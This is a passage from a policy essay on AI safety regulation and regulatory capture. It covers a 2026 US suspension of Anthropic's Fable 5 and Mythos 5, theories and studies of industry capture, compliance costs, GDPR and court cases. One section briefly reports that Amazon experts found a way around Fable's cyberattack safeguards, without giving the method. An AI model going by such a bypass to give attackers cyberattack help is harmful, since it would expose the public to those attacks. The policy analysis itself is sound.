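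- Licensing: (0.70 × 0.010) − (0.30 × 0.020) = 0.0010 points, or 80,000 expected lives saved
- Disclosure: (0.90 × 0.003) − (0.10 × 0.001) = 0.0026 points, or 208,000 expected lives saved

Disclosure has the better expected outcome, even though licensing would achieve more than three times as much if it worked. If the chance that licensing backfires were 35% instead of 30%, its expected result would be a loss of 40,000 lives.

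Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that real lawmakers would have to make up these numbers too. But the comparison does not use the overall probability of extinction, the number they distrust most. The result depends heavily on whether licensing would backfire, and we can look for evidence of that, such as whether researchers moved abroad after earlier rules. Courts often ask a related question, whether a less restrictive measure would have served the same purpose.

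### Safety as an argument against oversight

Companies and officials also appeal to safety when they want *less* regulation. Jensen Huang, for example, cites safety in his case for building AI in the open. People who want to restrict open models cite safety too, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Both sides have a point, since outsiders can find flaws in an open model and criminals can remove its safeguards. Which effect is larger probably varies from model to model.

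*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that some firms use protective technology to avoid or weaken regulation. Meta, for example, promoted end-to-end encryption on Messenger as a matter of safety and privacy. Encryption also prevents Meta from reading the messages, which can spare it the cost of moderating them or handing them over to investigators. In 2021 Google urged the European Union to prioritize privacy-enhancing methods of training AI, adding that these methods would make it difficult to demonstrate compliance with the dataset requirements in the draft AI Act.

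Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in safety testing. Developers call their tests rigorous when they present voluntary safety policies, but "nascent" when lawmakers propose binding rules. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

A test might detect one dangerous ability reliably while the field as a whole remains too young for detailed legislation, so the two claims do not strictly contradict each other. But if the tests are too crude for a law to rely on, they are also weak evidence that voluntary policies keep anyone safe. Yew and Judge do not say that encryption or testing fails to protect people, or that companies adopted them in bad faith. Their evidence shows that a safety measure can also have another use, which lawmakers will miss if they consider only safety.

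### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The broadest appeal to safety in US AI policy so far came from an administration that had made opposition to AI regulation central to its agenda. Yet people who complain that "safety" can justify anything are usually criticizing safety advocates.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that the order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying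 abilities but fewer restrictions, only to a limited group.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

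The government did not publish the order, but reporters saw a copy. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a 2018 law that allows export controls on emerging technologies, and an export-control expert said the department had never used that power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use such models remotely and nobody exports them.

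Officials gave a more specific account anonymously. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken seriously a request to fix Fable's safeguards, after experts at Amazon found a way around them (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the government's first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

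Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if such a narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The R Street Institute argued similarly that a control truly based on national security would apply consistently across the industry.

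The charge depends on whether Fable's problem was the same as everyone else's. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave users access to the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities, which would set Fable apart from its competitors. Anthropic said it did not. A published test could have settled the dispute, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that the government had acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The article said that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime.

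In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of ..." and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision. The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a license, and Kessler said such letters do not require that review.

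By then the government had lifted the controls, first letting more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos on June 26 and then removing the restrictions on June 30. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In under three weeks, officials had cited national security to justify a complete shutdown, a release to selected users, and a conditional general release. New commitments or fixes may have justified each change, but the public had no standard for checking whether they did.

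### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

OpenAI took notice and, on June 26, limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

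A safety argument should count the cost of such delays. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that labs recover much of the expense of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

The administration finished the framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Fortune (2026), the public does not know which models the framework covers, what thresholds it sets, or who has early access as a "trusted partner". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

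On August 3 the five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations, among other grounds.

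Some of this secrecy may be justified. A detailed account of how the government tests for hacking ability could help hackers, or help a developer train a model to pass the tests. But that is no reason to hide who makes the decision, under what law, or how to challenge it. The senators had allowed for some secrecy by asking for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that the same power would let an administration secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and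 court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, Anthropic could have tried to show that Fable was no more dangerous than models already on the market, and the Commerce Department would have had to answer with evidence.

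## What evidence would show that a safety rule serves one firm?

Critics who accuse a company of shaping safety rules for its own benefit should give lawmakers evidence too. A testable version of the charge is that a rule costs the company less than its rivals, gives the public little protection in return, and has its current form because the company pushed for it. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how to prove such claims, mostly using examples from older industries such as trucking, banking and drugs.

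### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the view, then common among economists, that governments regulate to correct market failures. He wrote that regulation is, "as a rule", "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain his reasoning. Companies lack the government's power to coerce, so they try to turn it to their advantage. They may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not their first choice, because newcomers can claim them too, whereas a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. A grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement, has a similar effect because only newcomers bear the cost.

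Voters greatly outnumber companies, but one rule costs each voter so little that few bother to study it. A company with a lot at stake will hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns. Stigler did not think industries always got what they wanted. He allowed that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

Stigler's evidence was thin. In the 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and he found stricter limits where railroads carried freight over shorter distances. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short routes, so he inferred that the railroads had obtained the limits to hold back a rival. Carrigan and Coglianese describe another explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In a thinly populated state, trains have to carry goods farther and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so legislators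 who cared only about safety might have set looser limits there, producing the same pattern. A match between an AI law and Anthropic's practices could likewise reflect either the company's influence or legislators' concern for safety.

Stigler also assumed that what helps an industry hurts the public. Sam Peltzman, the economist who developed Stigler's theory, thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, had compliance costs that drove many smaller banks out of business. Showing that a rule hurts small firms is therefore only part of showing that it serves large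 firms at the public's expense.

Bruce Yandle, the economist behind the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, first assumed that regulators imposed needless costs because they didn't understand economics. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to educate the regulators. He found that many already knew quite a bit of economics, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Yandle illustrates his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws openly, and bootleggers benefit because their legal competitors have to close.

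Yandle's oldest example comes close to what the restatement objection describes. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the kingdom to match the dimensions of London's cloth, so only weavers elsewhere had to change. A uniform measure may also have helped buyers, so even here it would take more evidence to show that the rule served only one group.

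A coalition of this kind can form behind a good law or a bad one, so how the bootlegger profits is more revealing than the coalition itself. He profits by selling drinks to people who can't buy them at a bar, and each sale is one the Baptists wanted to prevent. Suppose that a government blocks an AI model because it can help with cyberattacks, and its users move to the sponsor's model. If that model is just as helpful to attackers, the sponsor has gained customers and the public is no safer. If it refuses to help them, the sponsor has still gained customers, but the public is safer. Yandle's original theory, which he called "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), does not distinguish these two cases.

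### A standard of proof

Carpenter and the historian David Moss tried to make accusations of capture more rigorous. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Wallach, who reviewed the book, notes their complaint that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish a cause. Their standard requires a critic to do three things:

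1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to produce the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

A company's support for a rule is at most partial evidence that the third requirement is met, since a company can also support a rule that was going to pass anyway.

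Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Proof of weak capture is a reason for lawmakers to amend a rule rather than repeal it, because repeal would make the public worse off.

A critic could apply this standard to California's SB 53 by arguing that the public interest requires independent checks on dangerous models. The legislature moved away from such checks when it dropped the bill's audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns. The clearest sign of outside influence on the bill is therefore a change that weakened it, whereas Anthropic's critics usually accuse the company of wanting rules that are too strict. Even this change would not prove capture, because dropping the requirement may have served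 the public if Kevin Frazier was right that too few auditors are qualified.

It is difficult to prove that lobbying caused a rule because companies do much of their lobbying in private. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, reports that several generations of researchers have found associations between government decisions and what industries want. Stigler's truck limits are one example. Dated drafts would be better evidence, especially if a clause appeared soon after a company asked for it and legislators could give no other reason for it. Researchers could also compare states where the company lobbied with similar states where it did not.

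Christine Todd Whitman, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said in her endorsement of Carpenter and Moss's book that people often invoke "regulatory capture" to question a regulation without trying to understand the science behind it. In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter reject the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulators, and say recent research has found that capture is a matter of degree.

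### When strict rules and lax rules both count as capture

Stigler's followers mainly expected established companies to seek strict rules that would keep out new competitors. Later scholars added that an industry can capture a government by persuading it to regulate too little. Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" for both, and *Reverse Regulatory Capture* adds cases where officials passively accept what the industry already does. The broader definition is more accurate, because companies lobby for both stricter and looser rules.

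Regulatory capture is a serious theory, but a critic who would infer it from every possible outcome has made it impossible to disprove. If a legislature passes a strict AI law, the critic can say that the leading companies wanted to exclude their rivals. If it passes a mild law based on existing practice, the critic can say that officials deferred to the industry. If it passes nothing, the critic can say that the companies escaped regulation.

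Critics can avoid this danger by meeting the first requirement in Carpenter and Moss's standard before they see the rule. Suppose a critic says that a good law on reporting AI incidents would inform the state of nearly every serious incident within 15 days and cost each covered company no more than 1% of what it spends on AI development. A law that costs small developers 5% and uncovers no additional incidents would fail as too strict. A law that exempts the models companies use internally might miss many incidents and fail as too lax. A law that met both conditions would pass, even if Anthropic had drafted it. The critic can still accuse companies of capture in either direction, but has now specified what kind of law would prove the accusation wrong.

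People will disagree about the conditions. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and received 14 distinct answers. Experts mentioned preventing harm in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some also wanted innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty or more power for communities. A critic who cares most about competition and another who cares most about preventing disasters could reach opposite verdicts on the same law. If both have stated their aims, they can at least see that they disagree about what the law is for, and neither has to accuse the other of serving a company.

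### What researchers have found in AI policy

In January and February 2024, before any of the current American frontier laws existed, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't succeeded in selling their products. The other said that such barriers made no difference when a training run cost a billion dollars.

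The first of these reasons no longer holds, because by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The second still partly holds, because a startup that can't afford the computing power will not reach the frontier under any law, but it doesn't apply to a rich company trying to catch up.

One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that they could avoid spending more on compliance while forcing "competitors … to be operating at that level". This is the motive alleged in the substantive restatement objection, and it is plausible, but the staffer was explaining why companies might support regulation in general. Another expert, from a think tank, worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would in effect set the agenda for regulation. Experts named agenda-setting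 as an important form of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues cautioned that accusations made during the debate could be premature, confusing or counterproductive. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common capture is, especially since the researchers found some participants through people they knew. But the experts' main worry was the opposite of the one Anthropic's critics usually express.

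Two years later, a larger project by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of influence in the news. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings with officials, hiring former officials, threatening governments with economic harm, and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 89 of the articles. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was evading the law, for example by ignoring privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These findings, too, are mostly about companies resisting rules.

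The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from an expert-assembled collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around major AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the expert collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The hiring of former officials appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second.

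The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles independently. At first, they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped anything they could not agree on. One researcher had classified a French AI company's partnership with a German defense startup as economic coercion of the German government, and the group decided that the term should cover only explicit threats.

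Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Each of the 249 instances in their data is a report of a company doing something that could lead to capture, not a captured policy. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the study documents industry action but does not show that it shifted policy. Its conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is therefore stronger than the data can support. Investigators can still use the list of instances to decide where to look.

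*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's article "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) for three reasons why AI in particular might be vulnerable to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. A regulator who depends on a company to explain its model can hardly tell when the explanation is slanted. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they have more of the data and can produce more of it.

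Metcalf's reasons justify more scrutiny of AI rules than of rules in a slow-moving industry with many small firms. They apply to strict and lax rules alike, so they don't show which AI rules are captured. But they are grounds for preferring rules that make the regulator less dependent on companies. A law that makes companies disclose their test results does this, while one that lets an official approve models based on private briefings could make the regulator more dependent.

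### How much do the rules cost?

Critics who fear that safety rules will entrench the leading companies usually point to the cost of compliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which treats this argument skeptically, summarizes it as the claim that startups that depend on venture capital would have to choose between complying and surviving. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) also notes that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. Few people have quantified these general claims.

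Scott Alexander is an exception. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in late 2025, he considered SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Dean Ball's proposed federal law. He estimated that METR and a similar nonprofit, Apollo Research, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. A large company pays higher salaries, so he supposed that it would spend $25 million to do similar work. He put the likely cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing would add a thousandth:

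$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%

People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested multiplying the figure by ten, which gives 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he expected to be required next. He estimated that if American companies could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these costs, they could still train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

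Rohit Krishnan agreed with many of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argued that a company can't keep compliance separate from its other work. Facebook's legal department had roughly 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thought it slowed the business by far more than that. He conceded that it probably prevents enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander replied in the comments that multiplying by ten had already accounted for this friction, and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said that Alexander was treating friction as a tax when it really limited how fast a company could move.

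The two models of friction can lead to very different answers. Ball points out that a lab recovers much of the expense of a frontier model in the first few months after release. If that period lasted six months and earnings were the same each month, a one-month delay that did not affect competitors would cost the lab a sixth of those earnings, or about 17%. However, SB 53 does not require developers to wait for approval, so a delay this long is much more likely under a licensing law. Neither writer offered data on actual delays, but researchers could now compare how long companies covered by SB 53 took to release a model before the law with how long they take now.

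Alexander was asking whether safety rules would help China, and his percentage does not show whether they would help Anthropic. That depends more on how the burden differs between companies than on the average. The same $25 million that adds 0.1% to a $25 billion training run would be 2.5% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on AI development, the lower spending threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. The smaller company might spend less than $25 million, since METR's whole annual budget was a fifth of that, but some of the cost would be the same regardless of its size.

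Compliance costs may also differ between companies of the same size. A commenter on Krishnan's post said that the leading labs, with the possible exception of xAI, already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, a law requiring these practices would add very little to most of the leaders' costs, and the companies that haven't adopted them would spend the most. This fits the former staffer's account of why a company might want its practices made compulsory. But a good law meant to make careless companies catch up with careful ones would have the same effect. Cost figures can't show which explanation is right without evidence that the practices reduce risk.

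### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018, is one of the best-studied examples of a technology law that may have helped large firms. It restricts how organizations collect and use personal data, and violators face large fines.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from gains in the relative shares of vendors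 owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on mobile apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They did not measure how much privacy people gained, so their figures don't show whether the law did more good than harm.

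These studies support the critics' worry that protective rules can favor large firms, but not the idea that such a rule must be a large firm's way of doing things. GDPR did not copy Google's or Facebook's treatment of personal data, and American technology companies had lobbied to weaken it. A critic who checked only whether the law matched a sponsor's practices would have missed its effect on competition.

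GDPR also covers far more organizations than the frontier AI laws do. It applies to almost any organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including small websites and app developers, whereas SB 53 covers only a few developers. Alexander drew a similar contrast with a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which would affect schools, hospitals and small businesses that *use* AI. He feared that under such a law one big company with a good legal team could become the "standard of care" and keep customers too afraid to try anything else.

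The vendor study suggests that this could happen to a smaller extent even under a narrow law. Websites dropped small vendors, perhaps because their owners feared fines and felt safer with a well-known name. Corporate customers could similarly start to see a published safety framework as a sign of quality and avoid startups without one, even though the law exempts those startups. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. Researchers who look for it should follow the market for several years, because measurements from the first week of GDPR differed greatly from those at the end of the year.

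### Four questions to ask about a rule

Lawmakers can't wait years for market data before they vote, but they can ask four questions about the text in front of them.

1. **Who is exempt?** An exemption for the sponsor's existing products, or a grandfather clause, is strong evidence that a rule is self-serving. An exemption for small companies points the other way, provided that it really covers the sponsor's likely challengers. Lawmakers should look closely at companies just above the line, and at exempt companies that rely on someone else's regulated model.

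2. **Who pays?** The useful figure is each company's cost as a share of its spending. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists ways to reduce the burden on smaller developers, such as scaling duties to a model's capabilities, providing free compliance tools, and giving grants to academic and nonprofit developers. A sponsor's reaction to such amendments is revealing. A company that wants protection for the public has little reason to oppose a change that keeps the protection and makes it cheaper for rivals, while one that wants protection from competitors has every reason to.

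3. **Must the sponsor change?** A rule is more suspicious if the sponsor can carry on exactly as before while its competitors have to change. Anthropic's habit of adopting a practice before asking for a law makes this harder to judge, because the company may have already paid for the change. Lawmakers should therefore also ask whether the rule would stop the sponsor from abandoning the practice later, and whether it creates any power that the sponsor doesn't control, such as a regulator's power to block its models.

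4. **Would a cheaper rule do as well?** Yandle described a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Managers could have achieved the same total reduction at much lower cost if the government had set one target for the whole plant. For AI, a law might accept tests from any qualified evaluator instead of requiring one company's method. If the cheaper version would catch the same dangers and the sponsor still insists on the expensive one, the sponsor needs to explain why. This is the hardest question to answer, because researchers have barely begun to measure how much danger any of these rules prevents. A critic who raises it should name the cheaper rule, so that others can compare the two.

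## How do courts and trade tribunals test a claimed safety purpose?

Courts and trade tribunals have tested claimed safety purposes for decades, typically when a government bans a product as dangerous and a seller from elsewhere replies that the ban only protects local producers or enforces local habits. How closely judges have examined the claimed danger has depended largely on whether the people the rule burdened could vote for the legislators who made it.

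### Liqueur and beer

In 1976 the German company Rewe-Zentral wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25%. Rewe sued, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice whether the minimum was compatible with the free movement of goods between member states. *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), usually called the Cassis de Dijon judgment, held that the minimum was incompatible.

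Germany had defended the minimum as a health measure, arguing that weak drinks induce a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The judgment mentions no study supporting this. The judges answered that Germans could already buy a very wide range of weak and moderately strong drinks, and that they diluted much of the strong liquor they bought. Germany also argued that heavy taxes on alcohol let producers who used less of it undercut competitors unfairly. The judges replied that a label showing the drink's origin and alcohol content would be enough to inform buyers.

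Germany had one strong argument, close to the reverse of the restatement objection. If every country had to admit whatever another country allowed, the laxest rules would spread everywhere, and "a single Member State could enact legislation for the whole Community". Striking down Germany's rule would therefore also impose one country's way on everyone. The court answered that a country may keep a stricter rule if it is necessary for public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax enforcement. Germany could not show that its minimum was necessary, and applying the same minimum to German liqueurs did not justify it.

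Eight years later the court considered Germany's beer purity law, which allowed only drinks made from malted barley, hops, yeast and water to be sold as *Bier*, with some exceptions for top-fermented beers. A separate law kept out beers containing additives. When the European Commission sued in July 1984, Germany's agriculture minister said his government was "thinking of the beer drinkers' health and not of staving off competition", according to The Press' *Germany's beer laws challenged* (1984).

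In *Commission v Germany* (1987), Germany defended its ban on beer containing additives before the European Court of Justice. It submitted experts' reports on the risks of additives in general, and argued that nobody yet knew their long-term effects, that they might accumulate in the body or interact with alcohol, and that Germans drank a great deal of beer. The judges accepted that a country may choose its own level of protection while the science is uncertain, and may require approval for each additive. But the country has to justify a ban, and Germany's own tables of permitted additives undermined its case because they showed that it allowed some of the additives used in foreign beer in all, or virtually all, other drinks. German law also gave brewers no way to apply for approval of a particular additive.

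Germany also argued that brewers didn't need additives, because beer made to the German recipe didn't require them. The court called this reasoning "a disguised means of restricting trade". Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the substantive restatement objection, because Germany used its own brewers' method to decide what every brewer needed. An AI law would have the same fault if it banned a rival's safeguard on the grounds that models built Anthropic's way don't need it.

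In *Entanglements of Scale*, Terrell attributes the purity law's rise from relative obscurity to the protectionism of Bavarian brewers between the 1950s and the 1970s. The court did not need this history to reach its decision. The ruling also left Germany free to require its own breweries to follow the old recipe.

### Hormones in beef

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to base food-safety measures on an assessment of the risk. During the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle that farmers had treated with growth hormones, because of a feared risk of cancer. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, complained to the WTO. In 1997 a three-person panel ruled against the Europeans on three grounds:

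- No risk assessment supported the ban.
- Europe treated similar risks inconsistently, in a way that discriminated against imports or disguised a restriction on trade.
- The ban departed from international standards without justification.

The WTO's Appellate Body reviewed these findings in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It upheld the first and reversed the other two. It also reversed the panel's view that a government must always first prove that its measure is justified. The complaining country has to make a plausible case first, though the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had done so.

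The ban failed because the evidence did not support the specific risk from eating treated meat. The Europeans had submitted studies showing that hormones can cause cancer, but these did not examine the residues left in meat. The studies that did examine residues concluded that five of the six hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. One scientist estimated that hormone-treated meat would cause one case of breast cancer for every million women, but he had not studied the residues himself. The Europeans also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and that inspectors might not catch them. The Appellate Body agreed that such risks can be considered, but found that nobody had properly assessed them.

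There was almost no evidence about the sixth hormone, MGA. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it, saying the material they knew of was confidential and proprietary. The Europeans still lost on this point. This is a troubling precedent for AI, because a regulator who must prove a danger could lose when the company that knows most about it refuses to share that information.

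The panel had suspected protectionism partly because Europe permitted carbadox, a growth promoter for piglets that was known to cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that banning the hormones while allowing carbadox was unjustifiable, but treated this only as a "warning" signal. The hormone ban also applied to European farmers, and there was evidence of real public anxiety after scandals over smuggled and black-market veterinary drugs. The Appellate Body therefore rejected the inference that the ban was meant to protect European beef producers. Europe still needed evidence of a danger to justify the ban, even if its concern was sincere.

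The dispute continued after the ruling. In 1999 the United States obtained permission to impose 100% duties on US$116.8 million worth of European exports, and Canada on CAN$11.3 million worth, according to TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. Europe adopted a new directive in 2003, this time citing a new scientific risk assessment.

### Iowa's trucks

American judges have faced the same problem between states. The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long held that this also limits what states may do when Congress has not acted. Iowa banned most trucks longer than 60 feet, including the 65-foot two-trailer trucks ("doubles") that neighboring states allowed. Consolidated Freightways, a national trucking company, had to use shorter trucks, take the trailers through Iowa one at a time, or drive around the state.

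Iowa said that 65-foot doubles were more dangerous than 55-foot trucks with one trailer. They took longer to pass, could not back up as far, and were somewhat more likely to jackknife. The trial lasted 14 days, and the evidence went badly for the state. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp* (1981) recounts, the company had compared its own trucks over 56 million miles for each type, on identical routes:

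| | 55-foot singles | 65-foot doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 106 |
| Injuries | 27 | 17 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

Iowa's statistician admitted that this was "moderately strong evidence" that singles had the higher injury rate. The state's transportation department had found no evidence from other states that doubles were less safe, and Iowa produced no witness who thought them more dangerous overall. The law cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year. It probably also caused more accidents, because trucks had to travel farther to carry the same freight. The head of Iowa's transportation department conceded this, but explained that most of the extra accidents happened in other states.

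The exemptions also made the law look suspicious. Cities on Iowa's border could admit the longer trucks, and an Iowa truck manufacturer could get a permit to ship trucks up to 70 feet long. In 1974 the legislature voted to allow 65-foot doubles, but Governor Robert Ray vetoed the bill, saying it would give "a great advantage" to out-of-state firms at Iowans' expense. The Association of American Railroads filed a brief supporting Iowa, which fits George Stigler's account of earlier truck limits.

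Iowa lost by six votes to three, but no five justices agreed on the reasoning. Justice Lewis Powell and three others weighed the safety benefit, which they found illusory, against the burden on commerce. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought judges should not decide whether the trucks were safe, and voted against the law because Iowa's real purpose had been to push traffic onto its neighbors. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the three dissenters, noted that 17 states and the District of Columbia also barred 65-foot doubles. He argued that judges should strike down a safety law only if its benefits are trivial and its burden on commerce is great. The following year Congress required every state to admit twin-trailer trucks on interstate highways, as the National Academies reported.

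### Eyeglasses and caskets

Judges are much more lenient toward a state law when a business argues only that the law treats it unfairly or unreasonably. In 1953, Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an ophthalmologist. The state said the law protected eye health. But the law exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses, according to PastPaperHero's *Williamson v. Lee Optical of Okla., Inc., 348 U.S. 483 (1955)*, and the Supreme Court conceded that an optician could often do the work without a prescription.

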